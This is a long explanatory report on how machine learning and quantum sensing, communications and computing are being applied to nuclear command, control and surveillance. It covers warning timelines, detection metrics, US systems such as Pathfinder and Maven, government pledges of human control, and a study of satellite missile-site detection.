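# AI and Quantum Technologies as Force Multipliers for Nuclear Command and Surveillance

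## What nuclear command and surveillance systems do, and what it means to multiply them

Nine states have nuclear weapons. Each needs to detect an attack, bring the decision on how to respond to whoever has the authority to make it, and send the resulting order to missile crews, submarines and aircraft. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, computers and links that do this. Nuclear intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the monitoring of other countries' nuclear forces, facilities and launches. Much of the work in both is picking out the few signals that matter from the many that don't. Machine learning, software that learns statistical patterns from data, is good at some versions of this task. Devices that exploit quantum physics may one day provide it with better measurements or speed up its calculations.

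### Authority and machinery

US doctrine distinguishes nuclear command and control (NC2) from nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), though writers often merge them. NC2 is the president's authority to direct nuclear operations through established command lines. NC3 is the equipment, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, calls NC2 the ways and NC3 the means. A program that cleans up a radar picture changes NC3 but leaves NC2 formally untouched, while a program that chose whether to fire would take over NC2. Shanahan, a US lieutenant general, worries most about the cases in between, where a human still decides but software has shaped what that person believes.

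The Pentagon divides the work into five functions, which Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, set out as follows:

- Situation monitoring: collecting and assessing information on friendly and enemy forces, emerging nuclear powers and other events of interest.
- Planning: drawing up and revising plans for the use of nuclear weapons.
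- Decision-making: the assessment, review and consultation that take place when leaders consider using or moving the weapons.
- Force direction: carrying out decisions to execute, terminate or disable, and preventing unauthorised use.
- Force management: assigning, training, deploying and maintaining the forces.

Situation monitoring involves most of the pattern-finding, so it is the obvious place to use machine learning. Decision-making is a different kind of task. The US Department of Defense says the president would hear about the chances of achieving the objective and about the diplomatic, strategic and legal consequences, and might consult allies.

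All five functions operate under what Cortino and Murphy call the "always/never" requirement. A valid presidential order must always get through, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. These two demands are in tension, because almost anything that makes launching faster and more reliable also makes a mistaken launch easier.

The U.S. nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) system is large and old. An estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 puts it at 250 separate ground, space and airborne systems, most of which also serve conventional forces. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a simpler Chinese system with no Cold War hardware to refit, and Indian and Pakistani systems with command hubs close to the political leadership, which raises the worry that one strike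 could disable them. The detailed example has to be American because there is far more public information about the U.S. system than about any other.

### One missile warning, minute by minute

Suppose Russia fires land-based missiles at the United States. The sequence that follows comes from Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

About one minute after launch, an infrared satellite detects the exhaust plume from the rocket motors, which burn for four to seven minutes. The satellite immediately sends its data to warning teams at several sites. The two most important are NORAD, the US-Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which would direct the nuclear forces. By minute four, the teams must say whether their confidence in the threat is nil, medium or high. If it is medium or high, staff notify the president and bring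 whichever advisers they can reach into a conference. At nine or ten minutes, the STRATCOM commander briefs the president on the threat and the possible responses, and recommends one.

Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight between about minutes 10 and 15, confirm the attack and refine the prediction of where the warheads will land. The president has until about minute 17 to choose. The Pentagon's command centre then checks the president's identity and transmits the order (minutes 18 to 20), crews authenticate it (20 to 22), and the land-based missiles leave their silos (22 to 27). The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30.

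*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) lists three tasks for the first minutes after a possible launch or nuclear explosion, based on a 2011 STRATCOM document that the command may since have replaced. Detection means finding the event against background noise such as aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means using the event's location and heading to judge whether it threatens anyone the United States protects. Notification means telling the command centres.

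US practice also requires dual phenomenology, which *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) describes as confirmation from "two independent information sources using different physical principles". The standard pair is infrared satellites and radar, because sunlight that causes a false alarm in one is unlikely to cause one in the other. Yet in Blair's sequence the president hears the first briefing before any radar has confirmed the attack, while Saltini and colleagues write that an alert goes out only after two independent systems have detected the threat. The two-sensor rule probably governs the final assessment and not the first call to the president, which would reconcile the accounts. If so, a president could be listening to strike options when the only evidence of an attack is heat signatures.

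Analysts disagree about how much time the president would have. Blair's figures leave roughly seven minutes between the briefing and the deadline. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best. Much of the gap may come from when they start counting. On Blair's schedule, a president who waited for radar confirmation at minute fifteen would have two minutes left.

Chambers and colleagues, who wrote their study at the request of Congress, reject the idea of a fixed countdown. They describe officials moving back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, with a nuclear strike as one possible outcome rather than the default. The president may also wait, because the submarines at sea would survive the attack and could answer it later. This is a fair objection to treating minute seventeen as the deadline in every case, but anyone who wants to fire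 the silo-based missiles before they are destroyed still faces a deadline. An attack could also come with less warning than a half-hour missile flight allows. Blair thinks that stealthy cruise missiles from submarines near the US coast would probably escape detection all the way to their targets.

### What nuclear surveillance looks for

Warning is the most urgent task of nuclear ISR, and it is hard because so many of the events detected are not nuclear attacks. Hayes cites six to twenty missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the Colorado base that runs the US infrared satellites. In a regional war, there may be hundreds in a day. The event that matters most, a nuclear attack on the United States, has so far never happened.

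Locating forces takes longer. Analysts look for silos, bombers, mobile missile launchers and submarines, in peacetime and in crises. Silos do not move, so a state only has to find each one once. Mobile launchers and submerged submarines are safe mainly because the enemy does not know where they are.

The remaining task is monitoring arsenals and tests, which includes checking compliance with arms control agreements. The United States has a dedicated network of satellite sensors for detecting nuclear detonations, and STRATCOM requires every explosion to be assessed separately, however many came before it. *An Introduction to Military Quantum Technology for Policymakers* (Krelina, 2025) suggests that quantum sensors might one day detect faint traces of nuclear tests, but adds that nobody has yet worked out how practical this would be.

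The search for launchers and submarines directly affects second-strike survivability, the ability of enough nuclear forces to survive an attack and retaliate. Deterrence depends heavily on this ability because an attacker who expects retaliation regardless has little to gain by going first. Shanahan argues that AI able to locate mobile launchers or submarines reliably would make a state less confident that it could retaliate and more tempted to strike pre-emptively. If, as Chambers and colleagues argue, survivable forces allow a president to wait, then a rival's gains in ISR can shorten the time available to decide, even if the president's own warning system is unchanged.

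### Four kinds of software

Rule-based AI follows instructions written by its developers. The Soviet Union and the United States brought it into nuclear command during the Cold War. Missile warning still relies on it to identify a launch, calculate the trajectory and pass the result to human operators, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2024). A typical rule raises an alert when a heat signature crosses a preset threshold or a track fits a ballistic path. Engineers can trace any output back to the rule that produced it, but a new type of missile, or a new way of flying an old one, requires new rules.

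In machine learning, developers supply example data, often labeled with the right answers, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model (its parameters) until the outputs match those answers. The trained model then applies the same parameters to new data, a step called inference. Developers can train a model to detect missile launchers without writing down what a launcher looks like, but if none of the training examples show launchers under camouflage netting, the model may well miss launchers hidden that way.

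Deep learning is machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. SIPRI credits it with better performance in three tasks relevant to nuclear command and surveillance: object detection, which finds and labels things of interest in an image; signal recognition, which identifies a source from its sound, heat, radio or ground-vibration pattern; and data fusion, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is there. However, the more parameters a network has, the harder it becomes to say why a given input led to a given output.

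Foundation models are very large deep-learning models that developers train on broad collections of data and then adapt to a particular field with a much smaller set. They include the language models behind chatbots and models that handle text, images and sound together. An intelligence service might use one to summarise reports or to search pictures by description. SIPRI warned that such models can produce false statements that sound confident, and that real nuclear crises provide very little data to train them on. The models have improved a great deal since 2024, but data from real nuclear crises remains scarce.

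### Three quantum families

All the quantum devices rely on three ideas from physics. A qubit is the quantum counterpart of a computer's bit. Its state is a combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1, written a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a and b are complex numbers and |a|² + |b|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |a|² and 1 with probability |b|². Describing n qubits together takes 2ⁿ complex numbers, so ten qubits need 1,024, but measuring them returns only ten ordinary bits.

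Entanglement links two or more objects so that measuring one determines the possible results of measuring the others, at any distance. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on quantum technology takes this definition from the National Academy of Sciences. The popular definition, that changing one particle instantly changes its partner, is less precise and wrongly suggests that entanglement alone could carry a message.

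Quantum sensing measures fields, motion or time through the response of atoms, photons or electron spins. Even a slight movement or change of temperature can disturb a quantum state, which is a problem for quantum computers but lets sensors detect very small changes. Krelina's examples include magnetometers, gravity sensors that might detect submarines or underground structures, very precise clocks, and navigation systems that need no satellite signal. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considers sensing the most mature of the three families, but it concluded that quantum radar offers no improvement over existing equipment.

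Quantum communications sends quantum states from place to place. In quantum key distribution, the best-known use, two parties share an encryption key through quantum signals, typically single photons. An eavesdropper cannot copy an unknown quantum state exactly, and trying to read it disturbs it, so the two parties can detect the intrusion. The encrypted messages then travel over ordinary networks. More ambitious designs would link quantum sensors or computers.

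A quantum computer manipulates the joint state of its qubits so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones become likely. It could bring large gains, but only on certain kinds of problems, and present machines are small and error-prone. Quantum computing is relevant to surveillance mostly indirectly, through quantum machine learning, in which a quantum computer does some or all of a learning model's calculations. In a hybrid system, the quantum processor does one step and ordinary computers do the rest.

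### Measuring a multiplier

A force multiplier lets the same sensors, weapons or people achieve more without being a weapon itself. Early-warning satellites are one example. The first US missile-warning radars gave commanders fifteen minutes' notice of an attack, according to the National Security Archive, and infrared satellites strengthened the system in the early 1970s. If a missile takes half an hour to arrive, a satellite that detects its launch in the first minute or so nearly doubles that notice.

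The basic measures for software that searches images or signals are recall, the share of real targets it finds, and precision, the share of its reported targets that are real. In a hypothetical satellite picture cut into 1,000 tiles, 20 tiles contain one missile launcher each, and the software flags 40 tiles.

| | Launcher present | No launcher | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 24 | 40 |
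| Not flagged | 4 | 956 | 960 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Recall is 16/20, or 80 per cent. Precision is 16/40, or 40 per cent. F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 / (0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.53. The false alarm rate is the share of empty tiles that the software flags, here 24/980, or 2.4 per cent. (For a sensor that runs continuously, engineers more often count false alarms per hour or per day.)

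If the same 20 launchers are spread over 100,000 tiles and the software is unchanged, recall stays at 80 per cent and the false alarm rate at 2.4 per cent, but there are now about 2,450 false alarms and 16 real finds. Precision falls to 0.65 per cent and F1 to roughly 0.01, solely because the base rate, the share of tiles that contain a launcher, is lower. The software still cuts search time by a factor of forty, even though it is nearly worthless by those two scores. An analyst who spends a minute on each tile would need 1,667 hours to check everything, but only 41 to check the tiles the software flagged. That search would miss four launchers. Whether the time saved justifies missing them depends on what the launchers could do and how long they stay in place.

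Operators can usually trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold at which the software or the crew raises an alarm. STRATCOM's 2011 instruction defines a "false report" as one for an event that did not happen or did not meet the reporting criteria, and a "mission failure" as a real event for which the operator did not release a report. STRATCOM demands near certainty for strategic warning. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in the field, it accepts more false reports in return for speed, since a soldier who takes cover needlessly loses very little. The F1 score does not reflect this choice because it weights recall and precision equally, which no nuclear commander would do. Operators can adjust the balance, but according to the instruction, as quoted by Hayes, "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated".

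A small increase in detection range, the distance at which a sensor can pick up a target, can produce a proportionally larger increase in the area covered. A fixed sensor with range R watches a circle of area πR², so doubling the range quadruples the area. A searching aircraft or ship sweeps a strip about 2R wide, so doubling the range only doubles the area it covers in an hour.

The time left to decide is the missile's flight time minus the time taken by detection, assessment and briefing before the decision and by transmission and launch after it. Software can lengthen it only by reducing the time that people and computers spend on processing. If better software cut Blair's four-minute first assessment to two minutes, and the briefing began two minutes earlier, the president would have nine minutes instead of seven. A president who insisted on radar confirmation would gain almost nothing,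 because a ground radar cannot detect a missile until it has climbed above the horizon.

A common claim is that machine learning improves nuclear warning, surveillance and support for command. SIPRI finds that writers often say it could improve every element of the nuclear deterrence architecture, and Saltini and colleagues expect it to reduce false positives and help confirm threats faster. The claim fails for a particular task if the software neither finds more real targets than existing methods at the same false alarm rate nor saves time, or if it saves time only by allowing more errors.

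The other claim is that quantum technology will amplify AI, not replace it. The Congressional Research Service reports suggestions that quantum computers could advance machine learning, and raises the possibility of pairing AI-enabled quantum computers with quantum sensors for surveillance. At least one product already combines quantum sensing with AI, a navigation system that the US company SandboxAQ announced in June 2024. The claim would gain support if a quantum sensor's readings became useful only after machine-learning software had cleaned them up. Evidence against it would include a quantum device that did the recognition by itself, or one whose contribution an ordinary computer could match.

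## What governments have put into service and what they have said

The oldest AI in missile warning, rule-based software that detects launches, is still in service. It has lasted partly because the same input always produces the same output, and nuclear planners have preferred systems they can predict and verify (Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025).

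Governments have disclosed much less about machine learning. Public information comes from generals' speeches, testimony to Congress, notices to industry and a handful of contracts, most of them American. A few systems are in daily use, some are experiments, and many others are only things that officers would like to have.

### In use: Pathfinder

Pathfinder is the clearest case of machine learning in daily use close to the nuclear mission. NORAD uses it to watch North American airspace for anything that flies, from bombers to hobby aircraft, except ballistic missiles, which have their own warning chain. According to C4ISRNET's *NORAD is using artificial intelligence to see the threats* (2021), Pathfinder can fuse data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. NORAD built the prototype in a little over a year with the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon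 office that adapts commercial technology. NORAD's regional sectors were already using the system by early 2021, according to General Glen VanHerck, then its commander. They had previously passed much of their data by telephone.

Some of the gain comes from Pathfinder's algorithms re-examining weak or confusing radar returns, which older systems discarded as clutter to avoid overwhelming operators. In effect, NORAD has lowered the threshold for flagging a possible target, presumably relying on the other sensors to weed out the extra false alarms. US forces in the Middle East have used the same algorithms to pick out drones, according to Defense Daily's *NORAD/NORTHCOM Pathfinder Algorithms Used in Middle East for Target Identification*.

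The evidence officials cite most often for Pathfinder comes from a 2015 incident in which a Florida mail carrier flew a gyrocopter through protected airspace and landed it on the lawn of the US Capitol. No single sensor system had identified it. When NORAD later ran that day's recorded data through Pathfinder, the software detected the gyrocopter, as VanHerck recounted in The Watch's *USNORTHCOM commander* (2021). This shows that the information was there and that nobody had put it together. But the test involved only one target, and the developers knew what they were looking for. VanHerck also did not say how many birds, balloons and light aircraft the software would have flagged along with it, so its precision is unknown.

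The claim about time is even less precise. Mike Brown, who then ran the Defense Innovation Unit, told C4ISRNET that crews have about twelve minutes to decide if they think an attack is coming through North American airspace, and that Pathfinder had "cut minutes off that". He presumably meant the time crews need, not the time they have. He did not say how many minutes it saved or for which kinds of attack.

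VanHerck often justified Pathfinder with a figure of 98 per cent, but reports differ on what it measured. *Defense Daily* quotes him as saying that NORAD had not been analysing about 98 per cent of the data from the North Warning System, the chain of radars across the far north of the continent. In *The Watch*, it is the proportion of relevant data, including civilian data, that organisations did not share with each other. Aranake, writing for *National Defense*, reports him as saying that the US military processes 2 per cent of everything it collects. All three could be true, but it would be a coincidence for three different measures to give the same figure. None of them measures how much of the neglected data was useful. Most of what a radar discards is weather, birds and ground reflections, so a system that analyses fifty times as much data will not find close to fifty times as many threats.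 *Air & Space Forces Magazine* reports a former NORAD commander's claim that Pathfinder processes more sensor data than the existing air-defence command system, but this also does not show how much of the extra data is useful.

Fusion also cannot recover what no sensor detected. General Stephen Davis, who commands the Air Force's bombers and land-based missiles, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2026 that drones had repeatedly flown into five of his eight bases during 2025. He adds in his statement, *FY27 Posture for Department of War Nuclear Forces* (Davis, 2026), that the systems at Barksdale, a bomber base in Louisiana, missed some of the intrusions. These local defences were not necessarily Pathfinder's sensors, but they were guarding nuclear forces.

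### Imagery, undersea listening and exercises

The main US programme for analysing imagery is Maven. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to detect objects in drone video, and in 2023 handed most of it to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures for the armed forces and the intelligence services. NGA's models mark vehicles, ships, aircraft and buildings for analysts to check. Commanders see the results in the Maven Smart System, software from the US company Palantir that combines them with other intelligence and helps staff choose and assign targets. Finding a mobile missile launcher is the same kind of task, and NGA very probably uses its models for it. As far as is publicly known, NGA has released no recall or false alarm rates for nuclear targets.

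AI for detecting submarines is further from routine use. In December 2023 the defence ministers of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which cooperate on military technology under the AUKUS pact, announced that they would put shared AI algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft. The algorithms process data from sonobuoys, the floating microphones that aircraft drop to listen for submarines. The ministers gave no detection ranges or error rates. The French navy has tried software from the company Preligens that sorts long underwater recordings, so that its specialist listeners can spend their time on the parts where vessels can be heard.

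*AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) cites a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. The report's author worried that AI, quantum computing and better sensors could together expose US missile submarines, and suggested considering road-mobile missiles as a supplement. The report is good evidence that some American analysts are concerned, but not that anyone can find the submarines.

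STRATCOM has also taken part in experiments with AI warnings. In December 2020, according to Air University, NORAD and several other US commands held a digital table-top exercise in which AI alerted them to a major adversary's movements. A second exercise in March 2021 involved all the combatant commands and aimed for earlier signs of what the adversary was about to do. Such exercises can show that commands are able to share an alert and act on it together, but not whether the alert would be right about a real adversary.

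### Requests to industry

When officials ask industry for new tools, they have to describe what their current ones can't do. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit asked for software to fuse sensor data into a constantly updated picture of space and missile threats. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, quotes the unit's admission that existing tools "struggle to distinguish closely spaced objects". This matters for nuclear warning because a single missile can release several warheads and decoys that travel close together. Existing tools also have trouble following emerging threats and keeping their models of those threats up to date.

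The most explicitly nuclear request came on 24 July 2026, when the Air Force published a request for information on an AI agent to help maintain the Minuteman III, the missile in all US silos. Data on the missile are spread across about 60 disconnected systems, including local hard drives, and staff spend many hours compiling them by hand to work out, for example, when a part needs replacing. The Air Force wants one interface that can combine design drawings, maintenance records and other data in near-real time. It admits that earlier attempts at a central digital system failed, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force seeks AI tool to help manage Minuteman III ICBM sustainment* (2026). The first phase would cover unclassified but controlled information, and secret material might follow. The Air Force describes no role for the agent in launching or operating the missiles.

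The Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center's *MMIII Data Aggregation and Visualization Request for Information (RFI)* is market research and offers no funding. Breaking Defense reported an August deadline for replies, but the RFI's listing gives 8 October, so the Air Force apparently extended it. Separately, the Pentagon awarded $31 million to the company Air, formerly Govini, for work that includes mapping weak points in the missile force's supply chains.

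Davis puts the share of Minuteman missiles fit for their mission at 98 per cent. With 400 missiles on alert, such a tool could make only about eight more available, so its immediate benefit would be saved labour. The longer-term benefit could be larger. Davis counts 410 ways in which ageing parts could affect the missiles' availability, and the replacement, Sentinel, is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thinks that keeping Minuteman going until 2050 is feasible but carries significant risks, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*. A tool that predicted failures early enough to order scarce parts might reduce those risks.

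### What US commanders say they want

General Anthony Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, called AI and machine learning "a force multiplier" in an October 2024 speech (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). His command was developing human-led, AI-assisted tools to support decisions in complex situations with little time. But he also said that STRATCOM still struggled to access its own data, which came in incompatible formats, and that new systems waited a long time for permission to operate. He wanted research into how errors might cascade from one AI model to another and into the indirect ways AI could enter nuclear decisions.

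In his March 2025 posture statement to Congress, Cotton said that STRATCOM would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but that "AI will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans." He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting" machine learning in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that most of the adoption had yet to happen.

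Davis's testimony a year later covers only the Air Force's part of the system but is more specific. His command is using analytics and machine learning to monitor its networks and defend them against intrusions and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network until it stops working. He promised that "a human is always in control". Network defence is a sensible early use because a false alarm there takes up an engineer's time but does not reach the president.

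At a 2025 symposium covered in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman proposed that AI should choose the fastest and most secure path for an order from the president to the forces. He said a human operator could not tell which of a hundred possible routes an enemy had compromised. He also insisted on a human in the loop, because if someone has corrupted the data, there may be no way of knowing that the output is wrong. These positions are hard to reconcile, because an operator who can't judge the routes can't do much to check the software's choice among them, although the operator could still confirm that the message is correct and has arrived.

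Cotton gave planning as his example. If a president asked for something new, Cotton would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. That would help a lot in a slow crisis but little in a sudden attack of the kind Blair describes, where the president chooses from options that planners prepared long before.

Mishra and Reiner think AI in NC3 is gaining momentum, because the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic statement of nuclear policy, did not mention AI directly, whereas by 2025 STRATCOM was asking for it by name. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged in June 2026 that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They added that progress had not stopped, citing cybersecurity for NC3, the use that Davis had described two months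 earlier. The two pairs disagree less than they seem to, because Mishra and Reiner compare official language over time, while Scharre and Depp compare the department's priorities at one moment. Neither pair offers spending figures, but the requests and contracts fit Scharre and Depp's view better, since the nuclear forces are publicly asking mostly for help with maintenance and networks.

### China, India, Russia, France and the United Kingdom

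China has published its principles but little about its equipment. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, the government said it was building up strategic early warning, command and control, and rapid response. Outside analysts think it is adding missile-warning satellites and several kinds of radar. Saalman, who works from Chinese technical journals, contracts and press reports, finds that a state aerospace company has been working since 2015 on deep learning to recognise targets from several radars at once. The Chinese air force's early-warning academy has reportedly worked on predicting the paths of hypersonic glide vehicles, which manoeuvre on the way down and so defeat the usual trajectory calculations. For missiles and bombers, much of Saalman's survey concerns what AI could improve, so it is weaker evidence of what China has installed.

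In a 2018 report from Tsinghua University, Chinese scholars suggested that better reconnaissance could reassure countries that distrust each other by giving leaders more credible information. They also feared, as Shanahan does, that software able to track mobile launchers would weaken confidence in retaliation. Their proposed remedies included attacking the sensors and deceiving the algorithms, though they recognised that either could cause an arms race or an accident.

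India has been less open. A 2003 government document gives a Political Council under the prime minister the power to authorise nuclear use. The defence ministry's production department did not use the word "nuclear" when it catalogued its military AI projects in July 2022. Saalman does find signs of AI in the manufacture of nuclear-capable missiles such as the Agni, and reports that Indian envoys to the United Nations have refused to discuss AI and nuclear weapons with her.

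Russia's best-known system is Perimeter, which Soviet engineers built in the 1980s to send launch orders to the missile forces if an attack had killed the leadership. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act. A Russian missile commander said in 2011 that the system remained in service. Perimeter was originally designed to follow fixed rules, so it offers little evidence about Russian machine learning. France and the United Kingdom have disclosed almost nothing about AI inside their nuclear command systems, beyond a joint promise with the United States about human control.

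### Promises of human control

The three governments made that promise in 2022, in a paper they submitted to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They said they would keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The US Nuclear Posture Review of the same year has nearly identical wording, and Cotton repeated it in March 2025, two months into Donald Trump's second term. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025. It has repealed other AI rules from the Biden years, but Saalman finds no sign that it has explicitly overturned this one.

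China has made a more limited commitment. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. In its white paper a year later, China wrote instead that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control, without singling out nuclear weapons. It had used a similar phrase at the United Nations in 2021. Saalman reads this as a sign that China's position is ambiguous and could change. A milder reading is possible, because the white paper deals with military AI in general, nuclear weapons are plausibly among the relevant systems, and China has not withdrawn the 2024 statement. Still, China could easily have reinforced the pledge in the white paper and did not.

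The US-China statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Software could filter the warning data, estimate the size of the attack and rank the president's options without violating it, as long as a person made the choice. The US formula also covers actions "critical to informing" the decision, so on a strict reading a human must be involved in the warning assessment too. But nobody has published a list of which actions are critical.

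The Pentagon uses a looser standard for conventional weapons. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and deliberately avoids the term "loop". Michael Horowitz, who helped to draft it, argues that the term wrongly implies that someone supervises a weapon until impact. His argument is reasonable for a guided missile but awkward for NC3, because most US NC3 systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, and it is not obvious which standard applies to a shared satellite or radar.

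Wider agreements have not filled these gaps. Neither China nor India endorsed the 2023 and 2024 declarations from the international summits on responsible military AI. The 2024 declaration, which 63 countries supported, stresses human control over nuclear use. India told UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 that human judgement and oversight were essential, but it was not referring to nuclear command. No government has proposed a way to verify from outside whether another is keeping its commitments. Experiments would have to test whether a human who is formally in control actually catches the machine's mistakes.

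### Maven in the Iran war

The largest recent use of AI in targeting was in a conventional war, the major campaign that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Scharre and Depp call it the most notable recent case of the Pentagon using AI for intelligence analysis and planning. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped to strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. This average does not show how long each targeting decision took, because many teams would have worked in parallel and planners had probably picked some of the targets well in advance.

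One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). Maven was reportedly running Claude, a language model from the US company Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

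The explanations are compatible. Software that helps staff work through a target list faster may leave them less time to notice that the information behind it is old, even when the software works as intended. A nuclear planner with an outdated list of launcher positions would face the same danger.

In most other ways, though, a campaign like this is only indirect evidence about nuclear systems. By Davis's account, the United States and Israel quickly gained overwhelming air superiority, which makes it much easier to keep watching a target and to strike again after a miss. An attacker trying to disarm a nuclear state would have to find nearly all of its launchers at about the same moment, and 1,000 successful strikes on other targets say little about whether it could. The campaign is even weaker evidence about missile warning, which depends on one judgement about an event that has never happened,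 whereas staff in a bombing campaign can learn from hundreds of results a day. The Iran campaign does show that a large military will rely on AI-supported targeting at high speed in a real war, and that months afterwards outsiders may still not know what the software contributed to a disaster.

### Announcements and measurements

Secrecy hides both failures and successes, so the public would probably not hear if Pathfinder had failed badly or if NGA could find nine launchers in ten. The United States looks far ahead of everyone else in nuclear AI partly because it publishes more. Saalman's ranking, which places China a distant second, measures official disclosure rather than capability.

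Officials also have reasons to sound confident. Commanders who testify to Congress are asking for money. Cotton told his audience in 2024 that superiority in information technology deters adversaries by making them uncertain, and that they must recognise American strength. A speech about AI is therefore partly meant to deter adversaries, and it would do so whether or not the tools worked.

One of the few concrete savings in the US record has no announced connection with AI. An airman who had taken a coding course wrote a single application to replace a large collection of outdated trackers, and Davis credits it with saving more than 10,000 hours of work a year. No commander has published a comparable figure for the machine-learning systems, such as hours saved, a false alarm rate, or the time an assessment took before and after they were introduced.

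## Tests of object detection in satellite images

Military commanders have not published error rates or hours saved, but university researchers have done so for one relevant task, finding missile sites in commercial satellite pictures. In a controlled test, the researchers already know where the targets are, so they can count the software's hits, misses and false alarms. Strictly, the scores apply only to the pictures in the test. When other groups have tried detectors on new places, new viewing angles and rarer objects, the scores have usually been lower, sometimes drastically.

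### From pixels to candidates

To a computer, a satellite picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness of each pixel. Marcum, Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites*, reduced a very large grid of this kind, covering part of south-eastern China, to a list of places worth a person's attention. Their method had five steps:

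1. The software cut the region into about 66,000 square tiles, and each tile into 289 "chips" 256 metres on a side. Neighbouring chips overlapped by three-quarters, so a site that straddled the edge of one would fit inside another. This produced 19.7 million chips.
2. A neural network extracted features from each chip. It slid small grids of weights, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the picture, multiplied each weight by the number beneath it and added up the results. A grid whose weights match a pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle, gives a high sum wherever that pattern occurs. Each layer did the same to the output of the layer before, so later layers could respond to larger shapes, such as a ring of launch pads.
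3. The last layer turned the features into two scores, s for "site" and n for "no site", and converted them into a confidence between 0 and 1, eˢ / (eˢ + eⁿ). The researchers kept only chips that scored at least 0.99, which left 9,278.
4. A real site usually triggers several overlapping chips, so the software merged detections that lay close together, giving nearer neighbours more weight. This left 2,079 candidates, which it ranked by their combined scores.
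5. An analyst went through the candidates in ranked order and accepted or rejected each one with a keystroke.

If each candidate takes up one chip, the analysts had 136 square kilometres to look at instead of about 88,640. The network had scored all 2,079 candidates at 99 per cent or more, but only 15 of them, less than 1 per cent, were real sites. The score is useful for ranking chips, but it is not the probability that a missile site is there, because one in five training locations contained a site and almost none of the real landscape does.

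### The Missouri search

The University of Missouri researchers had only 94 Chinese sites outside the search area to train on, very few for a network with 48 million weights. They used transfer learning, starting from a network that had already learned general visual features from 1.2 million ordinary photographs taken on the ground. They also made 9,504 versions of each picture by combining a black-and-white copy (a factor of 2), small shifts in eight directions (33, counting the unshifted original), a mirror image (2) and rotations in steps of five degrees (72). This turned 94 pictures into 893,376. For examples of empty ground, they used four places five kilometres from each site.

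The copies help a network recognise sites in other orientations, but they add no new sites. This was apparently enough for China, where the network averaged 98.2 per cent accuracy on pictures held back from training. The same design, trained on more than 2,000 sites around the world, reached about 96.5 per cent on its own held-back pictures. The researchers attributed the difference to Chinese sites looking more alike, and suggested building a separate detector for each country or region.

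Three students then searched the area by eye. They averaged about 700 hours of experience with satellite imagery but had never looked for missile sites. They found two sites that were missing from the public list of 14, bringing the total to 16. Four people with no imagery experience and two with more experience reviewed the software's candidates instead.

| Searchers | Method | Average time | Recall (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
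|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three students, about 700 hours' experience | By eye | 59.9 hours | 85.4 | 95.2 | 90.0 |
| Four novices | Software's candidates | 42.3 minutes | 85.9 | 94.8 | 89.9 |
| Two experts | Software's candidates | 43.0 minutes | 93.8 | 100 | 96.8 |

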